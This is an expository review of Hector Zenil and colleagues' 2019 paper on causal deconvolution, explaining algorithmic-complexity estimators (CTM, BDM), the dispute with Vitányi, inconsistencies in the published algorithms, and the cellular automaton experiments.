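# Causal deconvolution by algorithmic generative models: Hector Zenil's 2019 paper on separating mixed mechanisms

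## The problem the paper addresses and how it estimates complexity

Causal deconvolution splits a piece of data into parts according to the mechanism likely to have generated each. It judges a candidate part by the length of the computer programs likely to have produced it, whereas most techniques for sorting data compare how similar the pieces look. Hector Zenil, Narsis Kiani, Allan Zea and Jesper Tegnér, all at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, posted a first preprint in February 2018. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article, *Causal deconvolution by algorithmic generative models*, in January 2019. In the abstract, the four researchers call the approach "universal, unsupervised and parameter-free" and the work "mostly a conceptual contribution".

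In a simple case of the problem, an observer is given a row of a thousand zeros and ones. One program printed the first four hundred, and another printed the rest. The observer does not know where the join falls, how many programs took part or what they were, and has no other sample to compare. In harder versions, the programs run side by side and interfere with each other, or the data form an image or a network. In KAUST's *Causal disentanglement is the next frontier in AI*, Tegnér, who also works at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, described the plan as using algorithmic complexity "to isolate several interacting programs" and then searching for the set of programs that could have generated the data.

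An analyst would normally look for a change in the statistics. The standard measure is Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the frequency of each symbol or block of symbols. A row of zeros has zero entropy, and a fair coin has one bit per toss, the maximum. If the left part of the row is mostly zeros and the right part is an even mixture of zeros and ones, entropy is enough to locate the boundary between them, but it is not enough when the two mechanisms produce the same frequencies.

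Joining the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) gives the sequence 11011100101110111… As it grows, all blocks of a given length approach the same frequency, as they would in a series of fair coin flips. Yet a one-line program can generate the sequence by starting at 1 and repeatedly printing the number in binary and adding 1. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (Zenil, 2020) gives sequences of this kind as the reason to want a measure other than entropy.

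Another popular example is the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins with 0 and grows by appending its complement: 0, 01, 0110, 01101001. It never becomes periodic, and zeros and ones are equally common. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, offer it as a sequence that keeps a high entropy despite its short program. It is a less clean example than counting because it never has three equal symbols in a row, so two of the eight possible blocks of three, 000 and 111, never appear.

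### Program length as a measure

Algorithmic complexity takes the program itself as the yardstick. Fix a universal computer U, one that can run any program. The algorithmic (or Kolmogorov) complexity of an object x is the length in bits of a shortest program that makes U output x and halt:

C(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

The short counting program can produce a million bits of the counting sequence with only about twenty more bits to specify where to stop. A program for a million coin tosses almost certainly needs about a million bits, because hardly any long string has a program much shorter than itself. By the invariance theorem, moving from U to another suitable computer changes C(x) by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two. The constant is the same for every x, but the theorem does not specify its size.

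No procedure can return C(x) for every x. *How Incomputable Is Kolmogorov Complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) gives the proof. If such a procedure existed, a small program could use it to go through the strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least m. That program would need little more than the digits of m, about log₂ m bits, yet it would print a string that has no program shorter than m bits, which is a contradiction for large m. One can still approach C(x) from above by running all programs up to some length for t steps, noting the length of the shortest that has printed x, and raising t. The estimate falls towards the true value, but there is no general test for whether it has reached it.

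Algorithmic probability approaches the same quantity from another side. Feed U with random bits from a coin. A particular program of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), and the chance that the machine outputs x is the sum over all programs that output x:

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over every p with U(p) = x

The sum behaves like a probability only if no valid program is the beginning of another. Under that condition, the values of m(x) over all x add up to at most one. Zenil uses π as an example. Typing digits at random produces its first 2,400 digits with probability 1 in 10^2400, while writing programs at random is far more likely to produce a short program for π.

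The coding theorem links the two quantities:

C(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1)

The O(1) is an error that stays below some fixed constant whatever x is. A made-up example shows why the link between m(x) and C(x) is plausible. If x has one program of 10 bits, two of 12 bits, and no others, then m(x) is 1/1024 + 2/4096, and −log₂ m(x) is about 9.4. This is close to 10, the length in bits of the shortest program, because that program contributes two thirds of m(x). So if m(x) could be measured by experiment, it could be used to estimate C(x).

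### Counting the outputs of small machines

The Coding Theorem Method (CTM) carries out that experiment with Turing machines, idealised computers in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. The experimenter picks a size, say five states and two symbols, starts every machine of that size on a blank tape, and lets them run.

Some machines never halt, and the experimenter has to decide when to give up on them. Up to four states there is an exact answer, because mathematicians know the longest run that any halting machine of that size makes. For four states and two symbols it is 107 steps, so a machine still running after that will run for ever. For five states Zenil and his co-workers used a cut-off of 500 steps. They then counted how many machines left each string on the tape and set

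D(s) = (machines that output s) ÷ (machines that halt)

CTM(s) = −log₂ D(s)

The five-state run covered 9,658,153,742,336 machines and took 450 days of computing. It only has to be done once, and afterwards anyone can look up a short string in a table.

Counting the machines that produce a string can indicate its program length, even though all machines of a given size have rule tables of the same size. A machine may halt after using only a few of its rules. The unused rules can then be anything, so many tables give the same output. Strings that take few instructions to produce are therefore much more common outputs than strings that take many.

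Zenil and colleagues give 010101010101 a value of 26.99 bits, which means that about one halting machine in 133 million produces it. The first twelve symbols of Thue–Morse get 33.13 bits, about four bits less than the highest value they list for a 12-bit string, which is 37.4 bits, or about one machine in 180 billion. Thue–Morse is therefore rated simpler than the most random-looking strings of its length. But all these values are more than twice the length of the strings themselves. A program that quotes a 12-bit string needs only 12 bits plus some fixed overhead, so 37.4 is a poor estimate of the length of the shortest program in an economical language, and only the differences between the values are informative.

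### From short blocks to large objects

CTM gives out quickly, since long strings are too rare among the outputs of small machines. The Block Decomposition Method (BDM) extends it by cutting a large object into blocks that are in the table:

BDM(x) = Σ [ CTM(bᵢ) + log₂ nᵢ ]

The sum runs over the distinct blocks bᵢ, and nᵢ is the number of copies of each. To use invented numbers, suppose an object consists of eight copies of one block whose CTM value is 25 bits. BDM gives 25 + log₂ 8 = 28 bits, whereas adding the block's value eight times would give 200. BDM adds only three bits for the repetition because a program that prints the block once can print it eight times if it also contains the number eight, which takes three bits.

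In the supplement to *Causal deconvolution by algorithmic generative models*, Zenil, Kiani and colleagues report cutting the data into non-overlapping blocks of 12 bits for strings and 4 by 4 cells for arrays, the largest sizes their CTM tables covered. The CTM values for arrays come from Turing machines that move over a grid instead of a tape. Arrays can represent both images and networks, because one can write a network as a square table with a 1 wherever two nodes share a link.

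If the eight blocks in the invented example all differed, each still worth 25 bits, BDM would give 200 bits even if one short program could print them in a row. Each block occurs once, so its log₂ term is zero, and the formula has no term for a rule that connects one block with the next. BDM also ignores the order of the blocks. Zenil and colleagues demonstrate this on a 24-bit string cut into three blocks of eight, where all six arrangements have the same BDM value even though one may form a pattern and another may not. Overlapping blocks reduce the problem but inflate the totals. In their worked example, a strictly alternating 18-bit string comes to 57.6 bits, because the window picks up both 010101010101 and 101010101010 and BDM adds the full value of each, though either is the other shifted by one place.

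At scales larger than a block, then, BDM detects little except repetition. The counting sequence, which shows entropy's weakness so well, is also a problem for BDM once it is long enough, because its 12-bit blocks occur in nearly the same proportions as in a series of coin flips. The 2016 paper directly tests how much is lost by cutting strings into blocks, using all 4,096 strings of 12 bits, for which the CTM value of the whole string was known. With 11-bit blocks and the greatest possible overlap, the rank correlation between BDM and CTM was 0.69, where 1 would mean the same order. With single-bit blocks it fell to 0.42, and BDM ranked the strings exactly as entropy does.

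Zenil's group accepts the general point. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) write that BDM converges in the worst case to the Shannon entropy rate, the average entropy per symbol over ever longer blocks. Any advantage over entropy must therefore come from how BDM scores individual blocks, which depends on the CTM table.

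### The dispute over CTM

Vitányi attacked that table in the 2020 review. The review criticizes only the estimator and does not discuss the 2019 article. But every BDM value in the article is a sum of CTM values, so an objection to CTM also applies to BDM.

The most serious objection concerns the O(1) constant in the coding theorem, which Vitányi complains that CTM papers mention and then ignore. The theorem's proof uses a special machine to decode a complicated code, and the constant has to cover the description of that machine, which Vitányi puts at much more than 100 bits. Vitányi describes the complexities under study as "say smaller than 20" bits, so the error term would be more than five times the quantity being estimated. The published values run higher than that, up to the 37.4 bits above, but a constant of over 100 bits would still be much larger.

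Zenil answers that other methods have the same problem. File compressors, the usual tool for estimating algorithmic complexity and one that Vitányi has used for decades, embody many arbitrary design choices, each of which also affects the constant. This is true, but it doesn't make the constant in CTM any smaller. A better reply is that the constant in the proof is only an upper limit on the error, so a large constant doesn't prove that the error is large. An error that raised every string's estimated complexity by the same amount also wouldn't change the ranking. But an error that varied from string to string by more than the gaps between the estimates in the table would ruin CTM, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

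The evidence here has to be empirical, so Zenil's team compared the output of Turing machines with that of cellular automata and of Post tag systems, which rewrite a string by deleting symbols at the front and adding others at the back. All three models can carry out any computation, and they ranked short strings in much the same order. The review shows the comparison for strings of five and six bits and reports that it extends to about 20. The order also mostly held when the team added states to the Turing machines, although the larger machines vastly outnumber the smaller ones and could have overturned it. Zenil quotes Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory, who found this agreement reassuring. The rankings agree best for frequent strings and are least stable for rare ones, which few machines produce and which CTM therefore rates as most complex.

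Zenil also reports that the CTM value of a string rises with the number of rules used by the smallest machine that prints it, and fairly describes this as a check of internal consistency. The test is weaker than it sounds because both figures come from the same population of machines, and the free choice of unused rules already links them.

Vitányi also objects that CTM papers refer to a universal machine where the theory requires an "optimal" one. Given a universal machine U, one can build another, U′, that does what U does on a program q only when it is given q twice in a row. U′ is also universal, but all its complexities are double those of U, so no constant bounds the difference and the invariance theorem fails. Zenil replies that people have to construct such machines deliberately, while the models they would naturally choose appear not to have this problem. The review suggests that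 most "natural" machines may be optimal or nearly so, but leaves open whether the natural models agree because they share some bias.

Vitányi criticised a formula for m(x) in the CTM literature that gives the i-th machine in a list a weight of 1/i. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the probabilities sum to infinity, but the definition requires them to sum to at most one. Zenil replies that CTM was never presented as algorithmic probability itself. He says that each run yields a distribution that sums to one, and that the total exceeds one only if the runs for successive machine sizes are added together instead of each updating the last. This is right for the ratio D(s), because it divides by the number of halting machines, but the formula Vitányi criticised still needs different weights.

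Vitányi objects to the phrase "the shortest program" because several programs may tie for shortest. Zenil replies that the phrase always follows a definite ordering of machines. No value in the table depends on the phrase. Zenil answers the criticism that CTM reaches only very short strings by saying that this is its purpose. Compressors sort 12-bit strings into only two to four groups, while CTM distinguishes 36. The finer distinctions are useful if they are correct, but the number of groups doesn't show whether they are.

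Vitányi and Zenil also disagree about what natural data are like. Vitányi defends compressors on the assumption that such data contain no "complicated mathematical constructs" such as π, so a good compressor finds most of the regularity. Zenil objects that this excludes the very objects for which algorithmic complexity and entropy differ. The objection seems sound, at least for the 2019 article, because its cellular automata are the kind of construct Vitányi sets aside. Vitányi prefers alternatives such as restricting the data to a known class of models, or computing a short list of candidate programs that is certain to include a nearly shortest one. Zenil objects that nobody had yet turned the short lists into a working tool.

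Vitányi concludes that CTM is "only suggestive and cannot be proved correct". Zenil contests the tone more than the substance. The rebuttal lists things that CTM and BDM do not prove: that the reference machine is optimal, that the constant is under control, that the invariance theorem applies, or that the rankings are robust. On its online calculator, the group makes a stronger claim, describing the constant as "apparently" under control. In the 2026 paper, a general defence of CTM, Zenil and colleagues cite the earlier work on the stability of rankings across machine models and say that the values "possibly" depend little on the machine, provided it is a natural one. They also grant that the constant "can be substantial for short objects", which are the only objects CTM measures.

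Vitányi has thus established that no theorem guarantees that a CTM value is within a useful margin of the algorithmic complexity, and Zenil does not claim otherwise. Zenil's evidence supports the narrower claim that several ordinary models of computation rank short, frequently produced strings similarly. How far this suffices for causal deconvolution depends on how the method uses the values. It deletes or flips one element at a time and measures the change in BDM. If the alteration turns one block into another and the number of distinct blocks stays the same, an error common to all blocks cancels out. But if it turns one of several identical blocks into a new distinct block, the sum gains that block's full CTM value, including the common error. Zenil and colleagues note that the separation algorithm would work with any other estimate of complexity, so a better one could replace BDM, but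 their 2019 results rest on BDM.

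## How the algorithm separates the parts

To find where one mechanism ends and another begins, the method removes one element of the data at a time and measures whether the rest becomes easier or harder to describe. For a network G and one of its links, or edges, e, the information contribution is

I(G,e) = C(G) − C(G \ e)

where G \ e is the network without e. In practice BDM estimates both terms. A positive value means that the network has a shorter program once the edge is gone, so the edge was complicating it. A negative value means that the network needs a longer program without the edge. A value near zero means that the edge hardly matters. Zenil, Kiani and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Causal Deconvolution of Intertwined Data and Networks by Generating Mechanism*, the last preprint of the article, call a positive contribution information loss and a negative one information gain,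 since the total falls or rises when the edge goes.

Suppose one random link joins two complete networks of 20 nodes each, where every node is linked to every other node in its own network. A short program can draw the two complete networks, but to add the joining link it must also pick out one of 400 possible pairs of nodes, which takes log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits. Deleting that link shortens the program by the same amount, so the link's contribution is about +8.6. Deleting a link inside one of the complete networks instead lengthens the program by about 8.6 bits, because it must record which of the 380 links is missing, so that link's contribution is about −8.6. *An Algorithmic Information Calculus for Causal Discovery and Reprogramming Systems* (Zenil, Kiani and colleagues, 2017) gives the joining link as an example of a positive element, without the numbers.

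BDM gives the same result for a different reason. The table of links has 40 rows and 40 columns, which divide into 100 blocks of 4 by 4 cells. If the nodes of one network are numbered first, nearly all the blocks are solid 1s or solid 0s. The joining link appears as a single 1 in each of two otherwise empty blocks, once for each direction. Deleting it leaves both blocks empty, so BDM drops their full CTM values and adds only 0.06 bits for the two extra copies of the empty block. Deleting an edge inside one of the networks puts a 0 in a block of solid 1s, so BDM has to add the CTM value of a new kind of block.

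This works only because of how the nodes are numbered. With the 40 nodes in random order, most blocks would be irregular mixtures of 1s and 0s, and deleting the joining link would only change one irregular block into another. The 2017 paper defines the complexity of a network as the lowest value over all numberings, but nobody can search them all. In the supplement to the article, Zenil and colleagues call the measure "quite invariant" to the choice of table. That description applies to the total for the whole network, and a shift that is small compared with that total can still be large compared with the effect of one edge.

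The contributions of single edges also do not add up to the contribution of the set. In one case from the 2017 paper, every edge of a node is negative by itself, but removing the node with all its edges is neutral. Zenil and colleagues still mostly test elements one at a time, because the number of possible sets doubles with every element added. As a result, the method can miss a join that has its own pattern. If each node of one complete network were linked to its counterpart in the other, a short instruction would cover all 20 links, and deleting any one of them would make the description longer. The method would then find a single mechanism, which may be the correct result.

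### Strings and images

The 2017 paper introduced this method as a "causal calculus", which the group later named algorithmic information dynamics. It starts from the idea that a small change affects a structured object strongly and a random one very little. Zenil and colleagues take a string that repeats 01 thirty-five times. If they flip one bit, the program that generates the string has to print it in pieces around the error. In a random string, a flip makes almost no difference, because the program already has to list every bit. One flip can't make a random string much simpler either, because a short program could then print the simpler string and flip the bit back, which would mean the original string was not random.

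They then separated two mechanisms on a small scale by deleting digits one at a time from a string of ten 1s followed by ten irregular digits. When they chose deletions that moved the string away from randomness, only 1s were left after four steps. When they chose deletions that moved it toward randomness, the ten digits left after ten steps were mostly from the irregular half.

For images, the software flips each pixel, since deleting one would leave a gap in the grid. Zenil and colleagues print the function for this in the supplement, written in the Wolfram Language. It subtracts the BDM of the flipped image from the BDM of the original and sorts the results from largest to smallest. A pixel with a high positive value adds to the complexity of the image, while a strongly negative pixel belongs to a pattern that the flip would break. Colouring the pixels by value gives a map on which regions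 from different mechanisms may stand out. The function ends with the sorted list, but captions in the supplement refer to a cutoff value for dividing the images, so the division must happen in a separate step.

### Two algorithms for networks

The user gives Algorithm 1 a network and the number of pieces wanted, N. The algorithm computes the contribution of every edge, then deletes every edge with the smallest positive contribution. It repeats these steps, recomputing every contribution each time, until the network is in at least N pieces. In the example of the two complete networks, only the link joining them has a positive contribution, so the first deletion separates them.

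Zenil and colleagues state the goal as finding the set of edges whose removal breaks the network into N pieces with the least total loss. Removing the edge with the smallest loss in each round may not produce this set, and they do not prove that it does. With M edges, the algorithm may have to evaluate complexity about M² times, because each round goes through all the remaining edges.

Algorithm 2 does not need N. It computes the contributions once, sorts them from largest to smallest into a list called the information signature, and looks for large gaps between consecutive values. Edges from one mechanism should have similar contributions, so a gap suggests a change of mechanism. The full signature of the two joined networks has one value of about +8.6 and 380 values of about −8.6, and the gap of 17 bits isolates the joining link.

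The threshold for a gap is log(2), or 1 bit, because the group uses base-2 logarithms. The argument for this threshold comes from the 2017 paper. A deterministic system computes each state from the one before. A program that reproduces the system's state after t steps must contain the rule, the starting state and the number t, and only t changes as the system runs. Writing t takes about log₂ t bits, so one more step adds log₂(t + 1) − log₂ t, which is never more than log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the original program could restore a deleted edge by running a little longer, the deletion should change the complexity by at most 1 bit. Zenil and colleagues take a larger change as a sign that the edge joins parts with different programs.

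In 2017 Zenil and colleagues had applied the principle to elementary cellular automata. Such an automaton is a row of black and white cells that changes step by step according to one of 256 rules, with each new cell depending on the old cell and its two neighbours. Stacking the successive rows gives a picture. The researchers shuffled the rows, deleted each in turn, and ranked them by how much the deletion changed the picture's estimated complexity. Deleting late rows changed it least, because the rule can regenerate them from earlier ones, so the ranking put the rows of many pictures back nearly in order.

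The principle applies better to the last row of an automaton than to an arbitrary edge of a network. A short program can draw a complete network, but removing an edge from the pair above changes the complexity by 8.6 bits because the program must then specify which edge is missing. Neither algorithm would delete that edge, because its contribution is negative. The 2017 paper used a looser threshold. In its glossary, an element is neutral if its contribution is within log₂ n of zero, where n is the number of nodes, which gives 5.3 bits for 40 nodes. Zenil and colleagues do not explain why the later threshold is so much tighter.

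A threshold of 1 bit is also very fine for CTM-based estimates, because one bit on the CTM scale is not one bit of program length in any ordinary programming language. The researchers concede that a strict cutoff at log(2) "does not occur" in practice, and they add a tolerance, ε, to allow for the difference.

### Where the text and the pseudocode disagree

In a made-up signature, five edges contribute 9.0, 8.2, 7.9, 3.1 and 2.5 bits, and ε is 0.5. According to the text of both the preprint and the supplement, the algorithm makes no cut where neighbouring values differ by less than log(2) + ε, here 1.5 bits. The pseudocode in both documents instead cuts where |difference − log(2)| > ε, which here means a difference below 0.5 bits or above 1.5 bits. It would therefore cut between 8.2 and 7.9, while the rule in the text would not.

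| Neighbouring values | Gap | Rule in the text | Printed condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 and 8.2 | 0.8 | no cut | no cut |
| 8.2 and 7.9 | 0.3 | no cut | cut |
| 7.9 and 3.1 | 4.8 | cut | cut |
| 3.1 and 2.5 | 0.6 | no cut | no cut |

The printed condition thus separates the edges at 8.2 and 7.9 because they are too similar. This contradicts the idea behind the method, since two edges with almost equal contributions are the best candidates for a common source. Removing the absolute value signs would make the condition match the text.

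The deletion step doesn't match the stated purpose either. The algorithm first removes the larger value of the pair from the list, then deletes the edges whose contribution equals the largest value remaining. Even with the condition corrected, the gap of 4.8 would make it delete the edge at 3.1 and keep the three above it, although those three add the most complexity to the network. In a figure caption, Zenil and colleagues describe a different rule, which keeps an edge if deleting it changes the complexity by no more than log(2) + ε. All five edges contribute more than 1.5 bits, so this rule would delete them all. Algorithm 1 would delete the edge at 2.5 first, because it is at the bottom of the list, even though the researchers present Algorithm 2 as a version of Algorithm 1 that finds its own stopping point.

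Readers can't tell from the printed Wolfram function which rule produced the results, because the function makes no cut. There is an online application for networks, and its R code is public in *Causal Deconvolution of Networks*, a repository from Zenil's group, the Algorithmic Dynamics Lab. Anyone repeating the network experiments should check which condition that code applies before relying on the pseudocode.

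The preprint also contains a more principled stopping rule, which splits an object into more and more parts and stops when the programs for the parts become longer in total than they should be. For example, a program that prints a row of 1,024 ones must contain the number 1,024, which takes about 10 bits. Programs for the two halves must each contain the number 512, which takes about 9 bits, and their own printing instruction. Splitting the row makes the total longer, so the row should stay whole. Zenil and colleagues present Algorithm 2 as an implementation of this idea for networks, but it never computes the complexity of the parts.

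### What the user still has to set

In the preprint, Zenil and colleagues say N is the only parameter Algorithm 1 requires, then call the algorithm "truly parameter-free" because it has a natural stopping point. But Algorithm 2 finds that point only after the user supplies ε, which they say "substitutes for N". They suggest estimating ε from the differences within the signature but give no formula. The choice of ε can change the result. In the example above, the rule in the text makes one cut if ε is 0.5 and none if ε is 4.

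The supplement lists the overlap between blocks as BDM's only parameter, but the size of the blocks also affects the result. Block size depends on how much computing went into the CTM tables, not on the data. The user also has to decide how to number the nodes and whether to perturb elements one at a time or in groups.

The standard clustering method k-means sorts points into groups by their distance from a set of centres, and its user must choose both a measure of distance and the number of groups. Causal deconvolution needs no measure of distance between data points and no assumed probability distribution, and Algorithm 2 doesn't need the number of parts, though calling the method "parameter-free" overstates this.

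### From equal complexity to a common mechanism

The preprint's "main intuition" is that regions from the same mechanism will have programs of the same length. Separating data by source requires the converse, that regions with programs of the same length come from the same mechanism. Zenil and colleagues concede that this does not follow, but argue that it is likely for simple objects because there are few short programs. At most 1,024 programs are 10 bits long, while about a billion may be 30 bits long, so two unrelated parts are much less likely to share a program length by chance if both are simple.

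Their example is the complete network, which a program can generate from little more than the number of nodes, n, so its complexity is about log₂ n bits. If two parts both have a complexity near log₂ n, they write, the same algorithm almost certainly produced both. But they acknowledge that the empty network, which has no links, is equally simple, so complexity alone can't distinguish the two. A ring or a star also needs only n and a brief instruction, which puts its complexity a small constant above log₂ n. Exact complexities could distinguish these networks, but an estimate with an unknown error might not. For complex parts, the researchers don't infer a common algorithm from similar complexities, and say that the chance of one "exponentially vanishes".

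Algorithm 2 applies the same kind of inference to edges, treating similar contributions as evidence of a common source. If the edges of two different mechanisms happened to contribute similar amounts, there would be no gap to cut at. Neither algorithm compares the complexities of the finished parts.

### What "causal" means here

The preprint bases the method partly on the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a widely used mathematics of cause and effect. Pearl distinguishes seeing from doing. If D is a drug and L is lifespan, P(L | D) describes how long people live when they happen to take the drug, while P(L | do(D)) describes how long people would live if an experimenter gave it to them. The two can differ because people who choose the drug may already be ill. Zenil and colleagues call their approach a "perturbation-based causal calculus" in the published abstract, but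 only a "causal calculus" in the preprint.

The added word is accurate, but the method perturbs recorded data. Flipping a pixel or deleting an edge does not affect the system that produced the data, which may no longer exist. Zenil and Adams (2021), in *Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Cellular Automata*, describe such interventions as taking place "at the data level". They discuss a barometer that falls before a storm, and expect that a search would find short programs leading from the storm to the barometer but few leading the other way. Changing one entry in a log of barometer readings reveals how well that entry fits the rest, but testing whether the barometer causes the storm requires holding the needle still and seeing whether the storm comes anyway.

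One experiment in the same paper does intervene in Pearl's sense. Zenil and Adams flipped one cell in an automaton's starting row and ran the rule again. In one run of rule 54, the flip altered 69 per cent of the roughly 50,000 cells in the picture, yet the BDM changed by only 6.2 bits. The theory predicts a small change because the same rule and almost the same starting row produced both pictures. Flipping a pixel in the finished picture alters nothing else, but a program for the result must record the exception, and locating one cell among 50,000 takes up to 16 bits. The change in complexity therefore indicates how well a cell fits the pattern around it, but is a poor measure of how much the cell influences other cells. Rerunning the automaton also requires knowing the rule, which the user of causal deconvolution does not know.

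Zenil and Adams reply, in effect, that Pearl's calculus also has a gap, because somebody has to supply the causal model it starts from, while a search through small programs can propose models. This is an advantage, and a ranked list of candidate programs would be a sensible place to begin an investigation. But they go too far in suggesting that the approach could "potentially" cover all three levels of Pearl's ladder of causation, which are observation, intervention and reasoning about what would have happened under other conditions. They propose replacing the ordinary probability in P(L | do(D)) with algorithmic probability. That changes the weight given to each candidate model, but evidence about the effect of giving the drug still has to come from an experiment or from causal assumptions.

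The 2017 paper noted that "more than one model may explain" the same data, and gave this as one reason some of the shuffled automata were reordered incorrectly. In 2026 Zenil and colleagues explicitly described algorithmic information dynamics as "not a claim that algorithmic complexity alone identifies causal truth". Different mechanisms may fit the same observations, they wrote, so identifying the cause takes further assumptions, interventions or other information. The deconvolution preprint gives the example of cellular automaton rule 110, which can be emulated by combining two simpler rules, 51 and 118, so a picture that seems to come from one mechanism may equally come from two.

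## What the experiments showed

Zenil and colleagues generated all the test data in the preprint and the supplement themselves, using short programs they chose to produce strings, pictures of cellular automata and networks. They therefore knew the correct division in advance. They used no natural data, such as photographs or measured biological networks. In the published abstract, they likewise describe the numerical evidence as coming from "discrete dynamical systems such as cellular automata and complex networks".

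The simplest test appears in *Ab initio Algorithmic Causal Deconvolution of Intertwined Programs and Networks*, an early version of the preprint. Zenil, Kiani and Tegnér (2018) repeated 01 twenty-five times and added a random-looking segment. The estimated complexity behaved differently on the two sides of the join, whichever segment came first. They report finding the right number of mechanisms. For the repeating segment, they show a Turing machine with two states and two symbols that prints 01 for ever, using only two of its four rules.

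They acknowledge that the entropy of two-symbol blocks would also detect this regularity, so the test gives no reason to prefer their method. The machine they show captures the pattern but never halts, whereas the CTM table described earlier counts only machines that halt. A program for those fifty bits would need a few more bits to specify where to stop.

They then let two cellular automata interact for 60 steps. One followed rule 255, which turns every cell black, and the other followed rule 110, which produces irregular patterns of triangles. The method separated them, but this is another easy case because an all-black region has zero entropy.

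### Rules 60 and 110

The main test pairs rule 110 with rule 60, which also produces triangles. The setup comes from *Interacting Behavior and Emerging Complexity* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2015), which used it to model organisms competing for space. The two automata share white as a background, and each has its own second colour. When a cell and its neighbours contain only one automaton's colour, that automaton's rule determines the cell's next colour. The two colours meet in 12 possible neighbourhoods, and a separate interaction rule assigns one of three colours to each, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible interaction rules. The image used for analysis shows both automata in black, so colour doesn't reveal which one produced a cell.

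In the supplement, Zenil and colleagues use interaction rule 531441 and call the interaction non-trivial. But the printed code lists the rules in lexicographic order, so this is the last one, and it assigns the same colour to all 12 mixed neighbourhoods. Every cell where the two automata compete therefore goes to the same automaton. The supplement also describes an interaction in which the same mixed neighbourhood produces different colours at random, which no fixed rule can do. This one rule is a narrow sample, because Adams and colleagues ran 425,600 of the interaction rules and found that they could greatly change the complexity of the result, most of all when both automata were simple.

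Starting from a random row, the method flipped each pixel, mapped its contribution and used the largest connected region of similar values to divide the picture in two. The division followed the border between the two rules. Zenil and colleagues say they repeated the experiment 20 times with programs that behaved in different ways. The supplement shows three more pictures, described as "non-selected", all with rules 60 and 110 and the same cutoff. In each, a black mask covers one region "with high accuracy", according to the supplement. Zenil and colleagues give neither the cutoff nor the share of pixels assigned correctly, although they knew which rule had produced each pixel.

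As a check, Zenil and his coauthors report that the two parts differ significantly in how they respond to perturbation. This is weak evidence, because the method used those same responses to choose the parts.

The pictures show a successful separation, but one that is hard to attribute to program length. Each of the 256 rules takes eight bits to specify, and the rest of the program would be about the same length for either rule, so two regions of equal size have programs of almost equal length. By the preprint's "main intuition", the two regions should look like products of the same mechanism. Exact complexity wouldn't distinguish their pixels either, because recording a flipped cell as an exception takes about the same number of bits in both regions.

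The two rules produce different local textures, which BDM can detect because it scores blocks of 4 by 4 cells separately. Under rule 60, a new cell is black if exactly one of the old cell and its left neighbour was black. The top row of a block can be anything, but in each of the other three rows only the leftmost cell depends on cells outside the block. Rule 60 can therefore produce only 2⁷ = 128 of the 65,536 possible blocks. Rule 110 can produce up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and it produces some of them far more often than others because it settles into a repeating background.

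A simple count of blocks should therefore show two different textures. Zenil and colleagues say that the two halves of the last row, read as a stream of bits, have no clear statistical difference. That may be true of a single row, but their algorithm received the whole image.

### The unexpected third part

The stopping rule is supposed to stop at the true number of mechanisms, but here it returned three parts instead of two. Zenil and colleagues attribute the extra part to rule 110 being a composition of rules 51 and 118. Rule 51 swaps black and white in every cell, and applying rule 118 to the result gives the same row as one step of rule 110. Riedel and Zenil proved this equivalence in *Rule Primality, Minimal Generating Sets, Turing-Universality and Causal Decomposition* (2018).

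The proof is correct, but it doesn't explain a third region. Both rules act on every cell at every step, so no part of the picture belongs to rule 51 alone or to rule 118 alone. The same argument would also give every other automaton a second mechanism. Swapping the colours twice restores the row, so each of the 256 rules is equivalent to rule 51 followed by the rule with the same eight outputs in reverse order.

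Rule 110 can also be built from rules that operate side by side. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) assigned rules 36, 37 and 5 to successive cells in a repeating pattern and used three cells to represent each cell of rule 110. Three steps of the mixture reproduce one step of rule 110. This doesn't help explain the third part either, because the rules alternate from cell to cell instead of occupying separate regions. Noronha also found that the mixture takes more information to describe than rule 110 alone. A stopping rule that minimises total program length should therefore not split rule 110.

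A more likely explanation is that the picture of rule 110 contains two visibly different textures and the method separated them. Zenil and colleagues describe the third part as a split between two "regimes" of rule 110, and report that the difference between rules 60 and 110 was stronger. The method would therefore give the right answer if a user asked for two parts, but would return one too many if the user relied on the automatic stopping rule.

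### Comparisons with other methods

Zenil and colleagues tested whether BDM was necessary by replacing it with Shannon entropy and with a standard file compressor. The compressor gave a noisier version of the BDM map. Entropy gave every pixel the same value, so it could not separate anything.

This total failure probably comes from how they computed the entropy. Flipping a pixel either adds or removes one black cell. Unless exactly half the cells are black, these two changes lead to different entropies, so even the simplest calculation should give two values. The software would give a single value if it treated each row as one symbol, because the rows would almost always remain distinct after a flip. In the 2016 paper on BDM, Zenil and colleagues had described a better measure, which computes entropy over blocks of increasing size and keeps the lowest value. They did not report trying it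 on these pictures. The entropy of 4 by 4 blocks would have been the fairest comparison, since BDM uses blocks of that size.

Zenil and colleagues also compared the method with Partial Information Decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010. PID divides the information that several sources carry about a target into what the sources share, what each carries alone, and what appears only when they are combined. It has to consider every subset of the sources, and a picture with 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. They found this intractable and instead used a version that works on six-bit windows within each row.

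The other rival was the Normalised Compression Distance (NCD), which Vitányi, the critic of CTM, developed with Rudi Cilibrasi. If Z(x) is the compressed size of x, and xy is x followed by y, then

NCD(x, y) = [ Z(xy) − min(Z(x), Z(y)) ] ÷ max(Z(x), Z(y))

Normalized compression distance (NCD) is small when two objects share patterns, because they compress well together. NCD gave fewer than five distinct values across the picture, while the Block Decomposition Method (BDM) gave the most of the three methods. But when a six-bit window is compressed, most of the resulting file is fixed overhead. Zenil and colleagues had already written in 2016 that no compressor gives reasonable results for very short strings.

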